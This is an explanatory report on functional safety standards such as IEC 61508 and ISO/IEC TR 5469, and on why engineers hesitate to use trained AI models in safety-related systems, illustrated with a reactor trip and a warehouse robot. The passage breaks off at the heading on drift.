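# Why functional safety engineers distrust AI, and the conditions under which AI may be used in safety-related systems

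## How functional safety works and where AI enters it

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes sure protective electronic systems work when people need them. Examples include emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, interlocks on machine guards, and railway signalling. Many of these systems do nothing visible for years, and a fault can stay hidden until the system has to act. Engineers have therefore developed detailed rules for specifying these systems, building them, and convincing outsiders that they will work. Artificial intelligence fits those rules badly, and many practitioners either keep it out of protective systems or restrict its use. Their reasons depend on how they argue that a system is safe.

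### Safety functions and safety-related systems

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the field's base standard, uses an electric motor to explain functional safety in its basic guide (IEC, 2004). A thermal sensor that cuts the motor's power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety because it has to respond correctly to an input, and can fail to do so. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to an input.

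A safety function is a protective action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. A safety-related system is everything that carries out the action, including the sensors, the logic that reads them, and the actuators that close a valve or apply a brake. If the action depends on an operator, the IEC also counts the operator's critical actions as part of the system.

Engineers should preferably design a hazard out first, then add guards and protective devices, and then give information to users. Functional safety belongs to the second step, so designers should not start with a safety function. This order appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the unaltered Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

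This report uses two invented examples throughout. In the first, a control system adjusts the feed and cooling of a chemical reactor, and an AI optimiser sets the control system's targets. If the pressure climbs too high, a separate pressure trip closes the feed valve. In the second, a mobile robot carries pallets through a warehouse where people walk, and a camera with AI software has to detect anyone in the robot's path so that the robot stops.

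Every safety function needs a specification of what it must do and how dependably it must do it. IEC's guide illustrates both with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis shows that the blade must stop within one second of someone lifting the cover by 5 mm. In the risk assessment, engineers consider how bad an injury would be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often people lift the cover, then set the required dependability. They express it as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). IEC gives the blade guard SIL 2.

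### IEC 61508 and the safety lifecycle

The base standard is IEC 61508, whose seven parts cover general requirements, hardware, software, definitions and guidance. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety-related systems in any industry, and committees in some industries have adapted it. An IEC overview (2022) lists IEC 61511 for the process industries, IEC 62061 for machinery, IEC 61513 for nuclear power and IEC 61800-5-2 for power drives. Carmakers have their own adaptation, ISO 26262.

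The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third is close. The IEC catalogue entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting and lists a clarification on AI among the changes. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

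Under the standard, engineers follow a safety lifecycle, a sequence of phases from the first concept to the scrapping of the equipment. They first describe the equipment and its surroundings and set the limits of the study. They then carry out a hazard and risk analysis, which examines what can go wrong, how badly and how often. The safety consultant Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, stresses that this analysis covers the equipment and its ordinary control system, since safety functions come later. For the reactor, the team asks what could drive the pressure up (lost cooling, a stuck feed valve, a bad target from the optimiser) and what a rupture would do to people nearby. The team has to cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and unauthorised action.

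The team then defines an overall safety function for each hazardous event, stating what it must do and how much risk it must remove. They allocate that work to particular safety-related systems or to other measures, such as a blast wall. According to IEC's guide, engineers must determine the safety requirements fully before they start detailed design. After installation and commissioning, they validate the system against those requirements, then operate and maintain it. Modification is a separate phase, in which whoever changes the system goes back to the earliest phase that the change affects and repeats the work from there.

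Evidence from past incidents supports the heavy investment in early phases. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each to the phase in which its primary cause arose. IEC's 2022 overview reproduces the results: 44% in specification, 15% in design and implementation, 6% in installation and commissioning, 15% in operation and maintenance, and 20% in changes after commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the primary causes were present before the systems entered service. The sample is small, but wrong or incomplete specifications of what the system should do were by a wide margin the most common cause.

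An assessor, a person or body independent of the developers, judges whether the developers have met the safety requirements. According to IEC guidance reprinted by the automation company Omron in *What Is Functional Safety Assessment?*, assessors must be competent and adequately independent, and they review the activities and outputs of every lifecycle phase. Higher stakes require more independence. A separate person can be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. Developers often present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Assessors can seldom watch a protective system respond to many real emergencies, so they judge it mostly from specifications, design records, analyses and test results, and by whether they can trace each requirement through them.

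### Random and systematic failures

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. In a failure, the unit stops doing the job or does something other than what the job requires. The rest of the discipline depends on where failures come from.

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, as when a relay contact welds shut or a pressure sensor drifts until its reading is useless. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but a large population of similar parts fails at a fairly steady rate that engineers can use in calculations. If the sensor, logic and valve of the reactor's pressure trip together suffer one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and technicians test the trip once a year (every 8,760 hours), a failure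 will on average go undiscovered for half that interval. The chance that the trip is not working at a random moment is then roughly 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044. Testing twice a year halves that chance.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture, or in the procedures for using and maintaining the system. If a programmer enters the reactor's pressure limit in the wrong unit, the trip will fail on every demand, in every copy of the product. A spare channel with the same software doesn't help, because it contains the same error. ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats the standard's definition, in which a systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents. Engineers can't use component failure rates to predict how many such errors remain in a design.

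The standard therefore counters systematic failures by prescribing how people work. Its software part lists techniques for specification, design, coding, review and testing, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Engineers cannot measure the mistakes that remain, so they rely on methods that experience has shown to prevent or expose mistakes, and apply them more rigorously where more is at stake. According to IEC's 2022 overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but growing complexity forced them to pay far more attention to systematic ones. IEC says this shift led to the SIL concept.

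### The numbers behind a safety integrity level

A SIL sets a numerical target for dangerous failures and determines how rigorous the development must be. The form of the target depends on how often a demand arises, meaning an event in which the safety function has to act. Under IEC's definition, a function that faces no more than one demand a year works in low-demand mode, and its target is the average probability that it fails when a demand comes. A function that faces more works in high-demand or continuous mode, and its target is a number of dangerous failures per hour. The table combines the limits that Fowler reproduces from the standard with the risk reduction factors in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

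| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

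The two scales agree at the boundary between the modes. A year has a little under 10,000 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a hundred allows about one dangerous event per million hours. The upper limit of SIL 2 is one failure in a hundred demands on the first scale and one dangerous failure per million hours on the second.

The pressure trip operates in low-demand mode. The warehouse robot encounters people many times a day, so its stopping function operates in high-demand mode. At SIL 2, that function may fail dangerously at most once per million hours, or about once in 114 years of continuous operation. The SIL applies to the whole function, from camera to brake. A supplier may sell a component as suitable for SIL 2 functions, but the component has no SIL of its own.

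To find the SIL for the pressure trip, engineers start from the rupture frequency they can tolerate. Suppose the hazard and risk analysis sets this at 5 ruptures in 10,000 years, or 0.0005 a year, and suppose the pressure reaches the trip point once in ten years, a demand rate of 0.1 a year. The relation they need appears in IEC guidance, in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

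hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

The highest acceptable probability of failure is therefore 0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands, so the trip needs SIL 2, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. With yearly tests, the hardware would just meet the target, at 0.0044. The calculation doesn't cover the software, which would still have to come from a development process that satisfies the SIL 2 requirements.

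The multiplication holds only if the trip is adequately independent of whatever causes the demand. If the control system and the trip read the same pressure sensor, one stuck reading can both drive the pressure up and prevent the trip from activating. The demand rate also needs to be justified. As Fowler explains, engineers who claim that a function of an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours must treat that system as safety-related and develop it accordingly. The reactor's 0.1 demands a year come to about 1.1 per 100,000 hours. If control failures cause all of them, the claimed failure rate is just high enough that the control system need not be treated as safety-related.

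Fowler also cautions that reliability figures alone cannot show that equipment is safe. Even a safety function that never breaks down removes only part of the risk, because it cannot handle every situation. A feed valve that takes ten seconds to close will not stop a reaction that runs away in five. Engineers must subtract from this best-case reduction the risk from occasions when the function fails to act, and also the new risk it creates by acting wrongly, as when a robot brakes with nobody in its path and throws its load.

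### How a trained model is made and used

A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, whereas conventional software follows rules that an engineer wrote. To make the robot's person detector, developers collect thousands of images and have people mark where a person appears in each, but nobody writes a description of what a person looks like. The developers then choose a form for the model, usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations that turns an image's pixel values into a score for the presence of a person. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. There are often millions of them, and they typically start with random values. The training program runs images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the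 error. After many rounds, the developers fix the parameters and count the model's mistakes on images they did not use for training.

In use, the robot's computer puts each camera frame through the same calculations and compares the score with a threshold. A lower threshold detects more people but also causes more needless stops. If the parameters are fixed, the same frame normally yields the same score. Developers can also let a model keep learning in service, but its behaviour then gradually moves away from what they tested. They can train the reactor's optimiser on plant records in a similar way, and large language models learn from text to predict what comes next. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes such functions as based less on a specification than on observed data. It warns that a model can be wrong about important cases missing from its training data, and that an abundance of common cases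 can bias it against rare but real ones.

### Three places for AI

AI can work inside the safety function. For example, if the trained model that processes the robot's camera images misses a person and no other device is monitoring the area, the robot does not stop. The model's error is then a dangerous failure of the safety function, even if the hardware is working correctly.

AI can also run equipment that a conventional safety function protects. If the reactor's optimiser chooses a bad temperature target and the pressure rises too high, the pressure trip, which contains no AI, still closes the feed valve. The optimiser's mistakes are included in the calculation as part of the demand rate, so the trip must be more dependable if the optimiser pushes the pressure up more often.

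Finally, engineers can use AI as a tool while they develop a safety function. A language model might draft the trip's software or suggest hazards for the analysis. The model never runs in the plant, but an error in its output that nobody catches can end up in the finished system and cause a systematic failure.

These three uses make up the scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which grades AI by its role and by how far known methods can show a technique to be safe. Which use applies depends on the AI's job in the protection. If the warehouse owner assigns stopping to a laser scanner with conventional logic, and keeps the camera only to plan smoother routes around people, the same trained model is no longer part of the safety function.

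## Who doubts AI, and what the standards told them

Engineers who object to AI in safety functions can cite the base standard. Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3:2010, the part on software, grades techniques for software architecture. Its fifth row grades "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2018 post on the safety blog of the chipmaker Analog Devices, points out that IEC neither recommends the technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. Some readers treat the row as a ban on AI, while others think it concerns one unusual technique and has little to do with a trained model that detects people.

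### What "not recommended" requires

Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) who works on safety systems for the process industry, explains the grades in a course chapter on IEC 61508. If a technique is "highly recommended", developers who leave it out must explain why. If it is "not recommended", the advice against it is strong, and developers who use it anyway should justify doing so.

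The grade therefore still allows developers to use the technique if they can justify it. Suppose the warehouse robot's stopping function needs SIL 2 and its developers want the trained model to perform the detection. They would have to write down why they need the model despite the advice, and how they will obtain the assurance that a recommended technique would have given them. They would also have to convince the assessor, and may have little chance of doing so if the assessor knows no accepted way to check a trained model.

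The advice rests on a list of properties that safety-related software should have. Under IEC 61508, developers must produce evidence that the properties exist, and Annex C of the software part links each technique to the properties it supports, according to Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software*, another post on the company's blog. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, list five properties that AI may make harder to achieve:

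- correctness with respect to the software safety requirements
- freedom from intrinsic design faults
- simplicity and understandability
- predictable behaviour
- a design that people can verify and test

Lundteigen gives her own reasons for each of the first four. Most of these reasons follow from the fact that developers specify a trained model through its data and cannot review it as they would ordinary code.

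Both sources also make the advice sound stricter than its grade. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, although her own definition allows a justified exception. Sovrano and Masetti, computer scientists in Bologna and Pisa, write that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Both misstate the table, but they may have described practice well. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, knew of no published, complete safety argument for any AI application, so a developer who wanted to use the exception had no successful example to copy.

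### Fault correction or AI in general?

Jens Braband of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland argue that the row does not cover AI that performs the control function itself. They base this on the row's title, the row below it and IEC's explanation elsewhere in the standard.

The row below covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, and has the same "not recommended" grades from SIL 2 upwards. The explanation is in clause C.3.9 of Part 7, which describes AI that supports fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision. Braband and Schäbe conclude that IEC meant AI that reacts to faults in the control system, and that such reactions would make the system unpredictable. For example, if its sensor failed, the reactor's pressure trip might use AI to choose a substitute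 reading, and nobody could be sure in advance which reading it would choose. The robot's person detector is different because it detects people as part of normal operation and doesn't correct faults.

Braband and Schäbe then propose a way to assess AI in the control function. They accept that a trained model will sometimes be wrong and ask developers to predict statistically how often. The model is then allotted part of the failure rate that the SIL allows. For example, SIL 2 allows the robot's stopping function one dangerous failure per million hours. If the function's computer, wiring and brakes account for 0.4 of that, the model may account for no more than 0.6. The developers must also disclose the model to the assessor, who checks whether it suits the problem and whether its training data represent the conditions of use. This analysis is harder for more flexible models.

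Braband and Schäbe's proposal departs from normal practice by giving software a failure rate, as engineers would for a relay. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, describes the consensus in the field as analysing hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. Peter Ladkin, a safety consultant in Bielefeld, notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial (Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). An assessor could therefore agree that the row covers only fault correction and still reject Braband and Schäbe's alternative.

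The text of the standard favours their narrow reading, but there is also a reasonable argument for the broad one. In clause C.3.9, the AI follows rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification and check against it. That description fits symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Ladkin explains that engineers can mostly verify symbolic AI with standard methods, but not machine learning. If IEC advised against AI with rules that people can check, engineers have reason to be at least as careful with a trained model without such rules. The five properties also matter for any safety-related software, whatever the row covers. A developer who shows that the row does not apply avoids one explicit warning, but still has to show that the model is correct, predictable and testable.

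Clause C.3.9 describes AI as a very efficient support for the tasks it names, and the Analog Devices post quotes the clause as a sign that the advice against AI might one day change. IEC praised the technique in Part 7 and advised against it in Part 3 of the same edition, so it isn't surprising that careful readers disagree.

### The advice in other industries

Sovrano and Masetti claim that committees in other industries adopted the advice. They describe the rail, process and machinery standards as equally rigid about AI, and say that nuclear and aviation standards ban it at high integrity levels.

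The rail claim has independent support. Sovrano and Masetti cite EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, which EN 50716 has replaced. The newer standard has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its own table of architecture techniques, so the railway warning extends beyond fault correction. *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page from iTeh Standards, reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. The drafters want to clear up misunderstandings about AI without changing any requirement. They reject "less restrictive provisions" because the standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses are still immature.

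The draft would apply the rail table to the architecture of software that runs in service, but not directly to support tools or the production of source code. The table would therefore cover a trained model that helps to stop a train, but not a language model that drafts test cases. The draft does not rule out machine learning for a function with a SIL, but developers would have to follow the standard when developing the software of both the model and its training algorithm. CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and the catalogue gives April 2027 as the publication date.

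The evidence is weaker for the other industries, because Sovrano and Masetti name each standard without quoting it. Their claim is plausible for process plants and machinery, whose standards derive from IEC 61508, but it cannot be right as worded for aviation. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, grades software from level A to level E and does not use SILs, so it contains no ban "for high Safety Integrity Level". Aviation authorities may still be just as cautious about AI.

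ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, does not mention AI, according to both the Analog Devices post and Sovrano and Masetti. They drew opposite conclusions from this. Sovrano and Masetti reason that a standard that does not mention AI allows it. The Analog Devices author reasons that engineers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508, which advises against AI, for anything ISO 26262 does not cover. The same author observed that carmakers already seemed to be using AI widely. In December 2024, ISO addressed the gap with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to O'Brien, engineers have not yet agreed how to meet its requirements.

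### Engineers who would keep AI out

Functional safety engineers' views on AI appear in mailing-list posts, talks, blogs and guidance. These sources show which positions exist and how people defend them, but not how common each position is, because people who post on mailing lists are self-selected and firms that certify products have services to sell.

The bluntest objections come from the System Safety mailing list, which Bielefeld University hosts. In an October 2025 thread called *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Les Chambers wrote that nobody, including the developers, fully understands how AI driving systems work (Chambers, 2025). Chambers has spent 50 years on safety-critical systems, beginning with software that controlled potentially explosive chemical reactions. He argued that the most effective way to assure performance at SIL 4, or at ASIL D,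 the highest grade for cars, is to remove the AI. He considered attempts to write functional safety standards for such systems fruitless.

Chambers explained his reasons more clearly in an earlier thread from February 2025, *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*. He pointed out that IEC 61508 assumes a complete, correct and unambiguous specification that people can test against. In his account, Tesla's specification for its driving software is thousands of hours of video, and its final validation is putting the car on the road and counting how often the driver has to correct it. He concluded that existing standards do not apply at all where AI is part of a control system, and that engineers need new ways to validate it.

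Phil Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was more cautious in the same exchange. Responding to a talk on assuring open-source software, he extended his concern to machine learning. He wrote that the old practices seem to work, even though engineers struggle to explain exactly why, and that they contain lessons learned the hard way. He did not want to discard them wholesale before anyone could say why a new approach should be safe enough. Chambers replied that the old standards work because customers wrote them into contracts worth millions. Suppliers who wanted to be paid had to do what the textbooks recommend, such as recording requirements formally and having independent people check the software. If he is right, new rules for AI will need commercial pressure to enforce them as well as sound methods.

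In October, Bruce Hunter (2025) wrote with similar gloom that he missed the days of "fully proven functional safety systems", and quoted advice from his youth that being able to do something doesn't mean one should. But he also complained about internet-connected devices and cloud software being used in gas pipeline protection without any functional safety standard. He objects to people skipping functional safety discipline, whether or not they use AI.

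The October thread was largely about cars, because Tesla had just released its supervised self-driving software in Australia. Detecting people for a warehouse robot at SIL 2 is a narrower task with a lower safety target, so the objections may apply less strongly there. Chambers's rejection is also conditional, since he expected engineers to build neural networks that people can trust "in the fullness of time".

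### Engineers who want new methods first

Most bodies that have published on the subject accept that AI may be used in safety-related systems, but they object to the lack of proven ways to check it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, took this position in 2022 in a two-page paper by its safety policy panel, *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*. The panel acknowledged that AI was spreading in safety-critical products and bringing benefits, but judged that the available verification and validation methods did not yet give the same assurance as traditional ones. It called for human oversight in operation and maintenance.

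Two years later, a larger working group published the IET's guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Its contributors included former inspectors from Britain's workplace and nuclear safety regulators, along with engineers from air traffic control, defence and industry. The group describes a gap between how developers build AI and the methods that conventional safety standards recommend, and it expects developers to close this gap with alternative safety arguments. Developers normally show that an established technology is safe by conforming to standards, but British regulators also accept an argument from first principles where no suitable standard exists. The group recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains. It also warns that there is no agreed good practice for AI safety yet, so a company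 that follows the guidance may still fall short of the law.

The certification company exida takes a similar view. Molly O'Brien, a senior safety engineer there, lists seven standard software checks, including requirements tracing and unit testing, that engineers cannot apply directly to typical AI models. She wants new techniques for analysing both a model's behaviour and the data that represent its surroundings. exida is already working with carmakers and their suppliers on safety functions that include AI, such as lane keeping and automatic emergency braking. It also sells AI assessments and courses, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the problem is solvable. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Services*, its sales page, describes the challenges more mildly than O'Brien does, comparing them with those of any complex system.

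The Analog Devices post objects mainly to AI's complexity. Functional safety favours designs simple enough that people can see they contain no errors, and the post describes a system whose behaviour is not fully determined as hard to accept. Even so, it concludes that the benefits of AI may become so great that IEC has to change its advice.

Lundteigen thinks ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a way forward. In a 2024 talk with two Norwegian colleagues, she proposed using AI first for repetitive, time-consuming tasks around the safety system, such as classifying failure reports or comparing a new hazard analysis with past ones (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*). She expected AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases", and then with extra lifecycle phases for analysing the risks AI adds, preparing data, training the model and monitoring it in service. Existing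 functional safety standards do not cover those phases. Her colleague Thor Myklebust, of the research institute SINTEF, called IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" and recommended a safety case to fill the gaps.

Myklebust also noted that large companies had taken over from consultants in leading the standards work, with Siemens and NVIDIA leading IEC 61508 and NVIDIA leading TR 5469. NVIDIA sells the processors on which much AI software runs and would gain if AI entered more safety-related systems. Its engineers also understand the technology better than most, so their leadership doesn't show that the rules will be lax. But the people who write the rules may be less sceptical than those who post on the mailing list.

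Ladkin thinks engineers can't simply wait for better methods. Automated vision is so capable that developers of driverless vehicles already use it, although how to verify machine learning in safety-critical applications remains an open question. He therefore thinks engineers should find ways to enclose an unverifiable network within a safety-critical system and learn more from the network's internal structure and training history. He also argues that TR 5469's description of how AI works does not fit control systems whose networks adjust commands to an aircraft or a vehicle.

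### The cost of refusal

Michael Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, raised the opposite worry in the October thread. If he had to defend using AI in safety today, he wrote, people would ask why he took the risk, but one day he might have to defend not having used AI that would have prevented an accident. He reported that some colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it already has, perhaps for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

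Even Chambers partly agrees. A week after calling for the AI to be removed, he expected that mature neural networks would probably reduce collisions at the back of motorway queues, where drivers react late to stopped traffic, though he dismissed the idea that drivers can reliably supervise a self-driving car. He called it a paradox that the public bears the risk of immature systems now and may be safer later because of them.

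Ladkin describes an aircraft experiment that gives the argument some support. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. One aim was to let the pilot keep flying normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces, for instance through battle damage. If such a system works, leaving it out also carries a risk. But the flights took place over sparsely populated desert with a pilot on board, so they do not show whether the same design would be acceptable over a city.

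Sovrano and Masetti argue that IEC 61508 has harmed the environment by holding back AI that could cut emissions from coal-fired power stations. Their other examples include heaters for railway switches and the prediction of nuisance alarms in chemical plants. Several of these uses need not involve a safety function. If engineers keep a power station's optimiser separate from its emergency shutdown, Table A.2 does not apply to the optimiser, so the environmental harm comes from reading the table's advice too broadly. Sovrano and Masetti also expected IEC 61508 to be harmonised with European law or replaced by 2024, most likely in a way that would allow AI, but the 2010 edition is still current in October 2026.

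None of these authors estimates how many accidents the refusal of AI has caused or allowed. Such an estimate would have to compare AI with the protection people would otherwise have. A laser scanner that sweeps one level near the floor can miss a person who leans out of a rack above its beam, and a camera with a trained model might see that person. If the warehouse owner adds the camera and keeps the scanner, the model can prevent accidents without anyone relying on it for the required SIL, though the owner still has to check that it does not cause new hazards. If the owner removes the scanner, the model has to provide the scanner's protection, and Kindermann's argument no longer helps unless someone can show that the model does so.

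Kindermann disagrees with people who would regulate AI only lightly where it provides less risk reduction than SIL 1 requires. He objects that developers often put data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. Even at that level, he would ask them to manage their requirements and versions properly and to give solid proof that the concept works.

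## Why a trained model does not fit the usual safety argument

The developers of conventional safety software should be able to tell an assessor why any line of it is there. They identified a hazard, wrote a requirement to deal with it, designed a piece of software to meet the requirement, and tested that piece.

Suppose the warehouse robot detects people with a laser scanner. The hazard is that the robot hits someone, so the requirement is to brake when the scanner measures any object closer than two metres in two consecutive sweeps. One module compares each distance with the limit, another counts the sweeps, and a third commands the brake. Engineers can test the first module with distances of 1.99 and 2.01 metres, then test the connections between modules, then drive the robot towards a dummy. O'Brien explains that they also trace the code back to the requirements to check that the software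 does only what was required.

If the robot uses a camera and a trained model instead, the two ends of this chain do not change. The hazard is the same, and the engineers can still require the robot to brake for any person within two metres and drive it towards a dummy. The steps in between become difficult. Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes why a trained model is hard to check: it has no specification written in advance, engineers cannot separate its behaviours, tests cover it poorly, its outputs seem unpredictable, and conditions drift after release.

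### Training data in place of a specification

Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for the camera, because it would have to define a person in pixel values, including people who crouch, carry boxes or stand half behind a rack. Developers collect labelled images instead. According to ISO/IEC, the choice of training data and the formula that measures the model's error during training take the place of the specification. The data then specifies particular behaviours only implicitly. The developers may have added 400 images of crouching people because of a hazard, but they can't point to the parameters that detect crouching people. Terrier (2023) writes in *No Trust without regulation!*, a paper from the French research institute CEA List, that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that led to it, but generally cannot do so for the values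 in a neural network.

An assessor may notice that a written requirement omits people on ladders, but would find the same omission much harder to notice in 100,000 images. ISO/IEC also warns that training may fail to produce the behaviour that the developers intended, so even a complete set of images would not guarantee that behaviour. Developers can partly restore traceability by linking each hazard to a defined group of images and checking that the group covers all reasonable variations, but this still gives them no trace from the data to the model's parameters.

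Defenders of AI can reply that the comparison is unfair, because there may be no conventional software that recognises people in camera images equally well. Programmers cannot write rules for recognising a person if nobody can define one in pixels. This is a good argument against demanding a line-by-line specification for the camera, but it does not supply the missing evidence. The warehouse owner may also be able to use the laser scanner instead, which needs no definition of a person because it reacts to any object within two metres. It will stop the robot for a stray box, and it can miss someone who leans out above its beam, but engineers can specify exactly what it does. The defenders' reply is stronger for tasks that no simple measurement can perform, such as telling whether a pedestrian is about to step off a kerb.

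### Fixes that disturb each other

Engineers usually design conventional safety measures for different hazards so that they don't interfere with each other, and can then verify each one separately. They cannot do this with a trained model, because training it on additional images to reduce one risk changes parameters that it also uses for everything else.

Suppose tests show that the robot's detector misses crouching people. The developers add 2,000 images of crouching people and retrain the model, and it misses fewer of them. The same retraining may have lowered the model's scores for people in reflective vests, whom the old model detected reliably. The developers therefore have to repeat all their tests, including those unrelated to crouching.

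Developers can automatically repeat their tests after each change, which mainly takes computing time. These tests will expose any new error in the situations that the developers thought of testing. For all other situations, developers of conventional software can argue from the design that a change in one module did not affect the rest, but developers of a trained model cannot make this argument.

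### Full code coverage and a missed person

Engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute, because untested code may behave unexpectedly in service. This measure is useful for conventional software because, as ISO/IEC explains, the software's structure roughly matches that of the problem. Most models built from data lack this match.

A network with two neurons, the simple calculating units of which networks consist, is enough to show the effect. Let *c* be the contrast between a person's clothes and the floor, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much lighter). The robot must brake for anyone whose contrast is at least 0.3 in either direction. Suppose training has produced this network:

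h₁ = max(0, c − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, −c − 0.6)

score = h₁ + h₂

The robot brakes if the score is 0.1 or more. Engineers test it with a person in white (contrast *c* = 0.8) and a person in black (*c* = −0.9). The scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so the robot brakes both times. These two tests execute every line of the network's code. Each neuron is active in one test and inactive in the other, so branch coverage inside the network is also 100%. But for a person in grey overalls (*c* = −0.5), both neurons output 0 and the robot drives on.

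The fault is the number 0.6, which should be 0.2. An engineer writing the rule by hand could have made a similar mistake, and code coverage would not have revealed it either. But a reviewer would have compared the number in the rule with the 0.3 in the requirement, and a tester would have tried values just above and below 0.3. In a network with millions of parameters, no single number corresponds to anything in the requirement, and no single neuron has a task that engineers could test on its own.

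Stricter measures help only a little. If engineers count combinations of active neurons, they will notice that neither test left both neurons inactive, and may then find the person in grey. But a person with a contrast of −0.65 activates the same neuron as the person in black and still scores only 0.05. A network with 300 neurons can also have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Terrier likewise finds testing unsatisfactory because there are too many possible states and it is hard even to define what covering them would mean.

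The example also shows that fixing one behaviour can disturb another. If the developers lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0, the robot will brake for the person in grey, but it will also brake when the floor is empty.

### Small input changes and determinism

An attacker can often make a model give a very different output by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. The attacker uses an optimisation procedure to find the change. ISO/IEC adds that hardware faults and ordinary noise may also shift the output.

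In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a competition between programs that check neural networks. One task used three networks that recognise traffic signs, with three images for each network and five limits, from 1 to 15, on how far any pixel value could change. In 36 of the 45 cases, the winning program found an altered image that changed the network's answer, so at least eight of the nine pairs of network and image had a weakness within that range. Yet two of the three networks had recognised more than 95% of German signs correctly in ordinary tests. All three were binarised networks, a memory-saving type in which most parameters have only two possible values, so other networks may be less fragile.

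Few people would attack a warehouse robot this way, and random noise is much less likely than a deliberate search to produce such an image. The result still weakens the safety argument, because engineers who have tested one image can't assume the model treats nearly identical images alike. Adding another network may help less than engineers expect, since the same altered image often causes errors in networks of different designs.

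A network with fixed parameters computes the same score for the same image every time, as AI developers point out when engineers sometimes call AI unpredictable. ISO/IEC agrees that many models are deterministic and only seem probabilistic. Investigators can therefore replay a recorded image after an accident and reproduce the error. But repeatable results on one image are little evidence of how the model will handle a new one. The number of possible colour images of only 52 by 52 pixels has more than 19,000 digits, and the robot's camera will almost never record the same image twice. Determinism also means that the model's errors are systematic failures. If the model misses a person in a certain image, it and every copy of it will miss that person each time they process that image.

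The claim of identical scores assumes that the software versions and computing platform stay the same. Ladner and colleagues had to keep both fixed when they checked the competitors' answers, because rounding and the order of calculations can change a result close to a threshold. Developers who test a model on one computer and install it on another should check that the difference doesn't matter.

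### Drift and continued learning

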